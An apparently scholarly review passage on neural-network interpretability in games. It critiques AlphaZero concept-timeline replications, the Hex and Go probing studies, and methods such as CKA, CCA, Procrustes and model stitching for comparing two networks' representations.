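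Testing 209 concepts doesn't make up for having only two networks. Several of the Stockfish concepts are also middlegame and endgame versions of the same term, so they would tend to match or fail together. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 small networks on the same group composition task, and some solutions appeared in only a minority of runs, which a sample of two can miss.

The comparison also lacks a numerical measure of agreement. This matters because plots can look alike for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Here are some invented scores for one block at five checkpoints:

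| Training steps | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility, run A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| King safety, run B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two rows have a correlation of 0.97, even though they contain scores for different concepts in different networks. If most concepts become decodable at around 32,000 steps, almost any two plots will look consistent.

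A better test would check whether each concept's plot in run A is closer to the same concept's plot in run B than to the plots of other concepts. Shuffling the concept labels many times would show how much agreement arises by chance. Subtracting the score that a probe gets from the raw board would also help, since that part is identical in both runs. The researchers already had all the scores this test needs, so the missing number is a gap in the analysis and doesn't suggest that the runs disagreed.

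Both runs used the same training settings, and McGrath and colleagues caution that when concepts appear depends on those settings. A training step is an arbitrary unit. If each step drew 2,048 positions instead of 4,096, the network would need 64,000 steps to process as many positions as it did in 32,000. Training schedules also often lower the learning rate at fixed steps, which shrinks each adjustment to the weights, and networks tend to improve suddenly when this happens. Two runs on the same schedule could therefore improve at the same time because of the schedule.

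Training choices such as batch size and learning rate should affect the order in which concepts appear less than the exact step at which each one appears. If king safety followed material in runs where these settings differed, that would be stronger evidence that chess itself, or gradient descent in general, imposes the order, but the two runs can't test this.

The replication supports agreement in decodable concepts under one architecture and one set of training settings. It does not establish whether the runs also agree in geometry or mechanism. Runs that agree in decodable concepts may still play differently, since AlphaZero runs can end up mainly playing different openings.

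### Does the search learn first?

Researchers can use Hex to check whether a network that encodes a concept also uses it. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. There are no captures and no draws. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent that Andy Jones trained in 2021 for a 9×9 board. The agent has a network with eight layers of 512 neurons and searches 64 nodes per move. Playing black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional Hex program.

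The researchers tested nine concepts. Seven are patterns that help a player connect. In a bridge, for example, two stones of the same colour have two empty cells between them that each touch both stones. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected. The other two are negative concepts, which identify moves not worth playing. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

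Lovering and colleagues generated boards with and without each concept and trained linear probes on the network's activations. As a control, they scrambled the boards by applying the same random rearrangement of cells to every board. The scrambled boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions.

A probe can learn this control task, unlike the random targets in the chess study. If the weights of a linear probe on the raw board are rearranged in the same way as the cells, the probe makes the same predictions on the scrambled boards as it did on the real ones. The difference between the real and control scores is therefore zero at the input, and any gap at a later layer must come from the network processing real Hex patterns differently from scrambled ones. Lovering and colleagues found a large gap both for concepts that win at once and for those that help only later.

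The behavioural tests put the agent in positions where it had to use the concept. To test a bridge, the researchers placed the pattern somewhere on the board, connected its stones to the player's edges, and added other stones to make the position valid. The opponent then filled one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent lost unless it filled the other. For negative concepts, the researchers had the agent continue the game against itself and checked whether it wasted moves on dead or captured cells.

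The agent started to do better on these tests about halfway through training. First, the correct move's score rose well above the average for all moves. Pass rates then improved with search before they improved for the policy network alone, and the agent could use the concepts in play around 60% of the way through. Probe accuracy generally improved later than behaviour, although both levelled off near the end. Two ladder-related concepts were exceptions. They were easy to decode early, perhaps because they occur along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements.

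Lovering and colleagues conclude that concepts appear first in the search and later in the network. The training method makes this plausible. A search can identify the saving move in a bridge by trying the alternatives and finding that they lose. Training then shifts the policy towards the moves the search favoured, and the network develops activations that identify bridges without a search.

The safer conclusion is that the agent could play correctly in these positions before a linear probe could easily identify the pattern. The search may not have the concept of a bridge, because it may only have found that one move works in one position, which requires no general category. The timing comparison is also limited because the passing rate and the probe's accuracy are not on a common scale, so we can't say which reached a given level first.

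If search finds concepts before the network learns them in chess too, that would be another reason for two AlphaZero runs to follow the same timeline. Both runs use the same search, which would find the simplest tactics first and pass them on to the network in a similar order. Nobody has tested this by training several runs with different searches and comparing their timelines.

### Encoded but not always used

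By the end of training, the Hex agent still made pointless moves in about 25% of the tests for negative concepts. Lovering and colleagues think the cause is more likely to be the training objective, which rewards winning but not winning quickly, than a failure to recognise some dead cells. In one self-play position, the agent gave a higher probability to a move that prolonged the game than to one that won immediately. It valued both moves at over 0.98, so the faster win offered almost no advantage. MoHex, by contrast, has an explicit rule to connect as quickly as possible.

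Testing how a network plays can therefore underestimate what it encodes, especially when the game is already won. Two runs might encode dead cells equally well but fill them at different rates, because nothing in training would push those rates to match.

Unlike AlphaZero, whose 3×3 filters build in which squares are adjacent, the Hex network also had to learn the layout of the board. Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's weights for different cells and found that, by the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights nearly matched the true neighbours. This match began to improve only after the first gains on the behavioural tests, so the agent didn't learn the layout before it started learning concepts. An AlphaZero chess run can't show the same order because its network has the layout from the start.

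### Do chess and Hex agree about depth?

In the Hex network, concepts that win the game immediately were easiest to decode in the final layers, while those that help only later were easiest to decode in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a consistent pattern in McGrath and colleagues' results, where higher layers also represent short-term concepts better than long-term ones.

The parallel between chess and Hex is loose. Attacks on pieces are short-term matters in chess, yet the score for Stockfish's threats term peaks early. In Hex, "short-term" means more narrowly that using the concept is enough to win. The closest equivalent in chess is an immediate checkmate, not an attack on a knight. It makes sense for the last layers to contain whatever directly determines the next move, but that would follow from the outputs being attached there, and would be true of many networks that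 otherwise have little in common.

The timing is even harder to compare, because it is given as a percentage of training, which depends on when the researchers chose to stop. Many chess concepts became decodable about 3% of the way through training, and the Hex agent began to improve on its tests at around 50%. If the Hex run had continued for ten times as long, the same improvement would have begun at around 5%.

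The Hex results also don't show whether separate runs agree, because they come from one trained agent, the strongest Jones had produced. Testing it on many generated boards makes the measurements more precise but adds no training runs. The 2022 workshop paper *Where, When & Which Concepts Does AlphaZero Learn?*, with Forde as first author, comes from the same group and project, so it isn't an independent replication.

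### Since 2022

No published study appears to have repeated the AlphaZero timeline analysis with more seeds. Later research has more often examined what a trained network contains.

Every concept in the chess and Hex timelines came from human players or from programs that humans wrote, a limitation that more seeds alone wouldn't fix. Studying a network through human concepts can reveal only the knowledge it shares with humans. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) instead looks for concepts in AlphaZero that humans lack, without starting from a list of human ones.

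The two AlphaZero runs could match on every concept that humans also have and still differ in M−H, the concepts that only the machine has. Differences may be most likely there, because basic concepts such as material are useful in almost every game, while a rarer idea might help in only a few positions and have several substitutes. Probing for 209 named concepts would miss such a difference. To find it, researchers would have to compare the two networks' activations directly, without deciding in advance which concepts to look for.

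## How are the insides of two networks compared?

To compare two networks' activations without a list of concepts, researchers first have to align the activations. They can't compare the 40th number in one network's layer with the 40th in the other's, because the order of a network's hidden units (the individual numbers that make up a layer's activations) is arbitrary. Researchers can use several other methods, but each ignores different kinds of variation between networks, so two networks can look nearly identical by one method and quite different by another.

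### Why units can't be matched by position

Each block of AlphaZero's chess network outputs 256 numbers for every square, one per channel. Swapping channels 40 and 41 in every block, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, only reorders the terms in later sums, so the network plays exactly as before. Which channel responds to which property therefore depends on the random seed. The architecture does fix the squares, so the activations for e4 in one run correspond to those for e4 in another.

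In some networks, the hidden units can also be rotated, which mixes them together, without changing the output. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of a network that only multiplies its input by two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Inserting a rotation O and its inverse gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which has the same output, but each hidden unit now responds to a mixture of what several units responded to before.

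AlphaZero's network isn't linear, since it sets negative values to zero. This step turns two units with the values 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get √2 and 0, which the step doesn't change, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

Brown and colleagues tested whether further training could compensate for rotating a layer. They took an image classifier, rotated its first layer at random, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they replaced the frozen layers with random ones. So in networks like this one, the directions of single units matter, and a comparison method that ignores rotations discards real information. Transformers, the architecture of recent Leela networks, pass information between layers along a mostly linear path, so later weights can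 compensate for a rotation more easily.

### Matching units one to one

The strictest method pairs each unit in one network with a unit in another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy. They correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of another network, then used the correlations to pair the units. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit still matches a copy of itself with doubled activations.

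In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best match in the other network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Some features had formed in both networks, while others had no single-unit counterpart. Two networks can hold the same information even when a unit in one has no match in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces and another only five, which would leave one unit unmatched. Researchers can also match features extracted by sparse autoencoders instead of matching raw units.

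Brown and colleagues found that units matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones, except in the narrowest networks they tried. By this measure, training made the wider networks less alike.

### Comparing whole layers

Other methods compare all of a layer's units at once. Let X be a table of network A's activations, with one row per position and one column per unit, and let Y be the corresponding table for network B. Centring the activations means subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column.

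Linear regression predicts A's units from weighted sums of B's, and the score is the share of A's variance that the predictions explain. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the networks symmetrically. It finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One common score is the average of the squared correlations. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either network's activations doesn't change this score, even if the transformation stretches some directions and shrinks others.

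Because of this flexibility, some linear map will fit almost any network to any other when there are fewer positions than units, as described earlier. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that if two layers each have as many linearly independent activation patterns as there are test positions, any score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish them. They also argue that scale is informative, because gradient descent tends to learn high-variance directions first and separately trained networks develop similar high-variance directions.

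Their alternative, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes scale into account. For centred activations,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator sums the squared dot products between every unit in A and every unit in B. It also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the kernels XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similar each network's activations are for each pair of positions. CKA therefore measures how closely the two networks' patterns of similarity match. Rotating the activations or changing their overall scale doesn't affect the score, but stretching them in one direction does.

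Procrustes alignment ignores the same differences. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings one network's activations as close as possible to the other's, then measures the remaining distance.

Kornblith and colleagues tested several methods on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design and different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether each method rated the corresponding layer in another network as the most similar. CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression and at most 15.1% for the versions of CCA. On transformers, all the methods did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA can rank layers by similarity, but not how much two networks share when they score, say, 0.9.

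### A worked example

Suppose network A has two units, one for material and one for mobility. Each column of the matrix X holds one unit's centred activations over the test positions. If the two columns are uncorrelated and have length 1, XᵀX is the 2×2 identity matrix, and its Frobenius norm is √2.

- Network B is A rotated by 45 degrees. YᵀX is a rotation matrix with a squared norm of 2, and YᵀY is the identity. The CKA with A is 2/(√2 · √2) = 1.
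- Network C multiplies the material column by 10. YᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so its squared norm is 101. YᵀY has 100 and 1, so its norm is about 100.005. The CKA is 101/(√2 · 100.005), or about 0.714.
- Network D keeps only the enlarged material column. The squared norm of YᵀX is 100 and the norm of YᵀY is 100, so the CKA is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

A linear probe can predict mobility perfectly from C, while D contains no linear information about mobility. Yet their CKA scores with A differ by only 0.007, and the CKA between C and D is 0.99995.

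The other methods give different results for the same four networks:

| Method | What it ignores | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching (average correlation of A's units with their best partners) | Order and scale of units | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression, predicting A | Any invertible linear map of the other network | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
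| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale | 1 | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation and overall scale | 1 | 0.774 | 0.707 |

CCA gives D a perfect score because it averages over the columns of the narrower network, and D's only column has a perfect match in A. Regression reveals the missing concept only when predicting A from D, since A predicts D perfectly. Unit matching is the only method here that penalises B, which has the same information and geometry as A.

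CKA barely separates C from D because mobility accounts for only about 1% of the variance in C. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while a score closely related to Procrustes alignment depends on the variance itself. The table reports this second score as Procrustes similarity. Removing mobility from C lowers its similarity to the original by 0.005 on this score and by 0.00005 on CKA.

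Larger tests show the same imbalance. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed the largest component from synthetic data, and the CKA with the original fell from 1.0 to 0.27. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the smallest components from ten language models trained from different seeds, then measured how well a probe could still classify sentences. Procrustes alignment tracked the loss of probe accuracy much better than CKA did. No method did best on every test, but Procrustes alignment was the most consistent.

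Two AlphaZero runs could have a CKA of 0.9 because the directions with the most variance in both networks encode which side is winning. A concept that matters in only a few positions would account for little of the variance, so one run could lack it without lowering the CKA much.

### Using one network's activations in another

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, whereas similarity scores only compare the activations as tables of numbers. Researchers take the early layers of network A, add a small connecting layer and attach the later layers of network B. They usually train only the connecting layer. If the combined network does nearly as well as the originals, A's activations must contain the information B's later layers need, in a form the connecting layer can translate. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on the convergence debate, traces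 this approach to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015.

Stitching doesn't detect differences that the connecting layer can undo, or information that B's later layers don't use. In the example, C's early layers could be stitched to A's later ones, because the connecting layer only has to shrink material. Stitching D's early layers to A's later ones would leave A's later layers without mobility. But stitching A's early layers to D's later ones would work, because D's later layers don't use mobility, so a fair test has to run in both directions.

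The connecting layer might also compute something new instead of translating, particularly if it is large. Later layers can sometimes work with poor input. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which random features replaced the early layers of a vision network without much loss. Stitching from an untrained network shows how much of the performance comes from these two effects.

Brown and colleagues also found a way to make networks easier to stitch. They copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze those blocks and trained the rest from random weights. The units in the two networks' later layers then matched much better than usual, and stitching the networks with no connecting layer did less damage. Doing this with two chess networks would make them easier to compare, but they would no longer be independent.

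A more specific test is to transfer a probe. Researchers fit a linear map from B's activations to A's on one set of positions, without using any concept labels. They then take a king safety probe trained on A and apply it to B's mapped activations on new positions. If the probe still works, B encodes king safety in the direction that the general map predicts. This is stronger evidence than training a separate probe on each network, because each probe can then find its own direction.

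Interventions can transfer in the same way. Let M be a linear map from A's activations to B's. If adding a vector v to A's activations makes A more likely to defend its king, adding Mv to B's should make B more likely to do so too. Of the methods here, this comes closest to testing whether the two networks use the same mechanism. It needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction may change the move. Even a successful transfer could mislead. In one of the group composition networks, interventions gave the expected results even though the explanation they were based on didn't fit that network.

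### What a score has to beat

A similarity score has no natural scale, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges, so a CKA of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Researchers need to compare it with the scores for untrained networks, randomly paired positions, and the raw input.

Random networks can score high on CKA. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained image classifier. On 20 images, the CKA between their first layers was 0.99. A trained network and a copy trained further on the same kinds of images scored only 0.95.

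Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones. But two untrained networks may also resemble each other closely, so similarity between trained networks doesn't necessarily come from training.

The random networks in Cui and colleagues' example agreed because similar images produced similar activations in both. To correct for this, the researchers computed a kernel K⁰ from the raw images and subtracted the part of each network's kernel K that K⁰ could predict, leaving K − αK⁰, where α is a regression coefficient. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The correction also made it easier to tell related networks from random ones in early blocks, but in the deepest blocks CKA could not distinguish them with or without the correction.

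In chess, K⁰ would largely measure how many pieces of the same kind two positions have on the same squares. Any two networks will tend to treat positions that share most of their pieces as similar. But correcting for the input removes only a linear effect, so two untrained networks could still agree because both transform the board in similar nonlinear ways. Researchers therefore still need the untrained baseline.

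The remaining baseline is the shuffled pairing of inputs described earlier. Any similarity that remains after shuffling can't come from the networks responding alike to the same position. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared image classifiers with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. For one type of recording, shuffling the pictures did not lower ordinary CKA.

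CKA can be high even for unrelated data when a layer has many units and the test set is small. Murphy and colleagues cite an approximate formula for the CKA of unrelated random data, which simplifies to P/(P + N + 1) for two networks with P units each and N positions. With AlphaZero's 16,384 activations per layer, the formula gives about 0.94 for 1,000 positions, 0.62 for 10,000 and 0.14 for 100,000. Real activations are correlated with each other, so the true chance level would differ, and shuffling is a way to measure it. A debiased version of CKA stays near zero for unrelated data.

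A plain shuffle of positions sets too low a baseline for chess because it pairs openings with endgames. Two networks could score above it just by distinguishing a full board from an almost empty one. Shuffling only among positions with the same material would show whether the networks' representations match in subtler ways. Alignment scores for Othello models need similar controls.

### An audit of vision networks

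Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, 2025) applied several of these methods to the same networks. They trained pairs of image classifiers with different seeds, using four convolutional architectures and two image collections. For each layer, they aligned one network's activations with the other's by matching units one to one, by a rotation or reflection (Procrustes), or by an unrestricted linear map. They scored each alignment by the correlation between the aligned activations on images they hadn't used to fit it.

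Linear maps scored highest, as the most flexible method must if its fit generalises. Procrustes alignment scored almost as high, which suggests that the paired networks differ mostly by a rotation and not by a stretching of some directions. Under all three methods, agreement was strongest in early layers and weaker in deeper ones. Procrustes alignment and unit matching also generally paired early layers with early layers and late with late, even across architectures.

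Unit matching scored lower, but still well above chance. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations before matching, scores almost always fell. For one architecture trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores ranged across layers from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. So the similarity between runs depended partly on their individual units. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that trained units match worse than untrained ones, because the two studies used different baselines. In vision transformers, Kapoor and colleagues found that rotation made no difference. If the same is true in chess, unit matching would be more useful for AlphaZero than for recent Leela networks, which are transformers.

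Most of the alignment arose within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy peaked. Networks also came to resemble a fully trained network mostly during that epoch. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the alignment comes mainly from the images' statistics, the architecture and early training dynamics, rather than from the final solution to the task. A pair of networks trained without labels showed the same pattern, which supports this view.

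The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because networks learn a good deal about the task in the first epoch of ImageNet, which contains over a million images, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure when in that epoch the alignment appeared. They also acknowledge that their metrics may fail to detect small changes that matter for the task, as CKA barely detected mobility in the example above.

Early alignment might also mean something different in AlphaZero, because its games change as it improves, while the image collections stayed the same throughout training. Two runs that aligned early would have done so on nearly random play, and might diverge or align again once their games became sensible.

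The audit covers many layers but repeats each comparison only a few times. The main results for each architecture and image collection come from one pair of seeds. The error bars measure variation between subsets of images, so, as with the two AlphaZero runs, we can't tell how much the results would vary with other seeds.

### Why ordinary games aren't enough

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with inverted colours. Early layers stayed about as well aligned as before, but deeper layers diverged. In those deeper layers, alignment was lowest on the sets where the networks were least accurate.

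If game networks behave like image classifiers, a comparison on ordinary games will overstate how much they share, especially in the layers closest to the move choice. Results from image classifiers alone can't establish this, because a strange chess position still follows the rules, while a silhouette has lost most of the photograph's detail. However, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a CKA score from a finite sample applies only to the sampled activations, unless the sample is rich enough to determine the rest, and this mathematical limit holds for any network.

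The choice of positions can change CKA greatly even when the networks stay the same. Suppose network A has a unit that is 1 when a player has bishops on both colours of square and 0 otherwise, and network B has a unit that is 1 when a player has at least two bishops and 0 otherwise. For single units, CKA is the squared correlation. If 4,000 of 10,000 positions have bishops on both colours, one has two dark-squared bishops and the rest have fewer than two bishops, the CKA between the units is about 0.9996. If a third of the positions have bishops on both colours, a third have two dark-squared bishops and a third have a single bishop, the CKA is 0.25.

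Adding a few strange positions to a large set of ordinary ones won't help much, because they will barely affect the average. Researchers would need to score unusual positions separately, such as those with several queens, promoted bishops or pieces on randomly chosen squares. Which positions are unusual also depends on the network, since AlphaZero trained on its own games, not human ones.

Scores based on nearest neighbours also depend on the size of the sample. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes a 2026 experiment by Koepke and colleagues, who compared vision and language models by checking whether examples had the same nearest neighbours in both. Agreement was about 0.135 with 1,024 examples, but only 0.001 with 15 million examples and a stricter test that counted only the single nearest neighbour. Agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable, so two chess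 networks may not show such a drop. But if a test set contains only two rook endgames, they will probably be nearest neighbours in both networks, even if the networks otherwise represent rook endgames differently.

A low similarity score on unusual positions wouldn't by itself show that two networks have different concepts. Both may play badly there, with activations that no longer track anything useful. Recording the quality of their moves alongside the scores would help to separate these cases. If both networks play strong moves in an unusual position but their deep layers score low on similarity, they are more likely to be solving it in different ways.

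## What do comparisons of Go, chess and Othello networks show?

Researchers have rarely applied these methods to game networks. The main exceptions are a study that compared two Go networks by probing and another that aligned the representations of several language models that learned Othello. Most chess research examines a single network, so comparing chess networks usually means comparing papers that used different methods.

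### Go terms in two networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their concepts from Go players' written commentary. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteer reviewers had annotated move by move in English. The 9,524 games on the standard 19×19 board contain 458,182 comments. Tomlin and colleagues picked the 30 most frequent Go terms in these comments, such as "atari" (a threat to capture on the next move). They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations in a position whether the reviewer's comment used each term.

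They also wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board itself: walls, cuts, eyes and ladders. A wall, for example, is a line of at least four adjacent stones of the same colour.

The two networks differed in training, strength, architecture and input. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play and is far stronger. The imitation network received seven grids, which sorted the stones by colour and number of liberties and marked ko (a capture that could repeat forever without a special rule). ELF received 17 grids, which included part of the game's history. Agreement between them therefore can't come from shared games or an identical setup.

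The score for each probe is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment uses the term above a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For each term, Tomlin and colleagues took the score from the best layer. These are some of the results:

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
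| Fuseki | The opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Thickness | Strength of a group | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | The initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. ELF scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, but never by more than 0.06.

Much of this correlation may arise because some terms are easier to predict than others. A probe could predict "fuseki" by counting the stones on the board, while "up" is hard to predict because it also has everyday meanings. The probes for both networks use the same comments, so the same terms might be easy to predict even from two untrained networks. Tomlin and colleagues did test an untrained copy of the imitation network, and the terms were significantly harder to predict from it. This shows that training raised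 the scores, but not that it made the two networks' scores correlate. Showing that would have required the correlation between a trained network's scores and an untrained network's.

The correlation is evidence, though, that neither network lacks a common Go concept that the other has. If "thickness" had been impossible to decode from ELF, with a score of 0.50 instead of 0.74, the correlation over the 30 terms would have dropped to about 0.88.

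The networks differed most on "ko", "eye", "atari" and "overplay" (an overly aggressive move), all of which were easier to decode from ELF. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the input formats could explain the first three. That explanation doesn't seem to fit atari. A group in atari has one liberty left, and only the imitation network received liberty counts, so atari should have been easier to decode from that network. ELF's greater strength could be the reason, but with only one network of each kind, we can't separate the effect of strength from the effects of architecture or training.

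Concepts were also easiest to decode at roughly the same depth in both networks. The four board patterns were easiest to decode in the early layers, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98, and the reviewers' terms in the middle to late layers, with averages of 0.68 and 0.70. The two AlphaZero runs also matched in depth, and this result extends that finding to networks with different architectures. But it is much coarser, because it only places two groups of concepts as early or late, and any network could probably detect four stones in a row more easily than it could assess the initiative. The terms' lower scores mostly reflect noisy labels, since reviewers often mention things that aren't on the board and leave out things that both players can see.

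Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to decode from both networks, though they were easier to decode from ELF than from the imitation network, which often misplayed them. KataGo couldn't be used as a third test because its input already includes ladders.

### Combinations of stones in KataGo

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for shapes that matter to KataGo without starting from a list of concepts. They removed stones from the board and recorded how KataGo's evaluation changed.

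Let v be the log odds that KataGo gives White of winning. The interaction between two stones is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Suppose that v is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1, which is the part of the evaluation that depends on having the two stones together. For a larger set of stones S, the formula adds and subtracts the evaluations of all its subsets:

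I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Each additional stone doubles the number of subsets, so Zhou and colleagues chose ten stones in each position, five of each colour, and left the others in place. This still gives 1,024 boards to evaluate per position. They also measured "or" interactions, in which any one of the stones is enough to produce the effect.

Between 80% and 85% of the interactions had a negligible effect. Most of the others involved many stones, and such large shapes tend to be specific to one position. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to KataGo's training games, which nearly always have similar numbers of black and white stones. Removing stones can therefore create unbalanced boards on which KataGo's evaluation is biased. The researchers developed a correction for this bias and compared the resulting shapes with the judgement of professional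 players. Many matched what the players expected, and a few conflicted with it.

The results come from one network, but the method could also compare two. Interactions depend only on a network's outputs, so researchers could calculate them for KataGo and ELF in the same position without aligning any activations. This would test in detail whether the networks agree in play, but not whether they use the same mechanism.

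### Stockfish's network and AlphaZero

Stockfish, the conventional engine that supplied many of the concepts in the AlphaZero study, has included a neural network since version 12. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, examined the network in version 14.1. It is much shallower than AlphaZero's and has no policy head, because it only evaluates positions for Stockfish's search. They used the terms of Stockfish's older handwritten evaluation as concepts, so their results can be compared with those of McGrath and colleagues.

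Both networks assign the pieces roughly the same values as chess textbooks do. In Stockfish's network, all the concepts were also easier to decode after the first hidden layer than from the input, but the gain varied a lot. The score for "winnable", a term that marks down endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while the score for "space", which counts safe squares in the centre, barely rose.

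It can be hard to tell whether two networks share a concept, as with king safety. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated how much each handwritten term helps explain an evaluation, averaged over all combinations of the other terms. King safety accounted for 0.086 of the variation in the handwritten evaluation, but only 0.019 of the variation in the evaluation by Stockfish's network. But in positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was better, they found that the network's was often more realistic about attacks on the king. They conclude that the network has found a different and better way to assess king safety. In AlphaZero, the handwritten term became a useful predictor of the network's evaluation later in training. These results don't show that AlphaZero has the concept and Stockfish's network lacks it, because the term is only one programmer's formula for king safety, and a network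 can assess king safety well without following it.

The most informative comparison concerns threats. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's activations already accounted for a queen that was about to be captured. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, McGrath's team attributed this to AlphaZero learning a policy (which moves to play) and an evaluation together. But Stockfish's network, which never learned a policy, also detects forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. So a network doesn't need to learn a policy to recognise such threats.

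The comparison is otherwise loose. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, Pálsson and Björnsson used 100,000 positions from a dataset that Leela had generated, and their penalty shrinks the probes' weights without pushing most of them to zero. The scores for individual concepts therefore aren't comparable. Leela's dataset is also listed as recommended data for training Stockfish's networks, so the probes may have tested positions that Stockfish's network was trained on. If so, that network also isn't fully independent of Leela.

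### Three papers on look-ahead, one Leela network

Besides their patching experiment, Jenner and colleagues traced how information about future moves travels through Leela. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Its 360 attention heads, spread across 15 layers, copy information from one square to another.

One head in layer 12 often copies information from the square where the third half-move of a solution will land to the square where the first will land. In effect, this lets a future move inform the choice of the current one. Jenner and colleagues cut this link, one of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

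The chess network also has 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third half-move of a solution is a knight move, the knight heads could help the network compute what the knight will attack from its new square.

These results come from a selected set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker Leela network didn't. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

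Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed this up by sorting puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third half-move went somewhere else. When all three half-moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, no single head had a strong effect.

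So even this one network does not use the same look-ahead mechanism everywhere, which complicates any comparison with a second network. Testing two networks on different mixtures of puzzles could make them appear to differ even if their mechanisms were identical, and averaging results across puzzles could hide real differences.

Cruz also found that the network uses information about moves further ahead. Disrupting the square of the fifth half-move affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. The seventh seems close to the limit of this look-ahead, since a probe predicted its square poorly, though better than it did from a random network. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests it considers more than one continuation.

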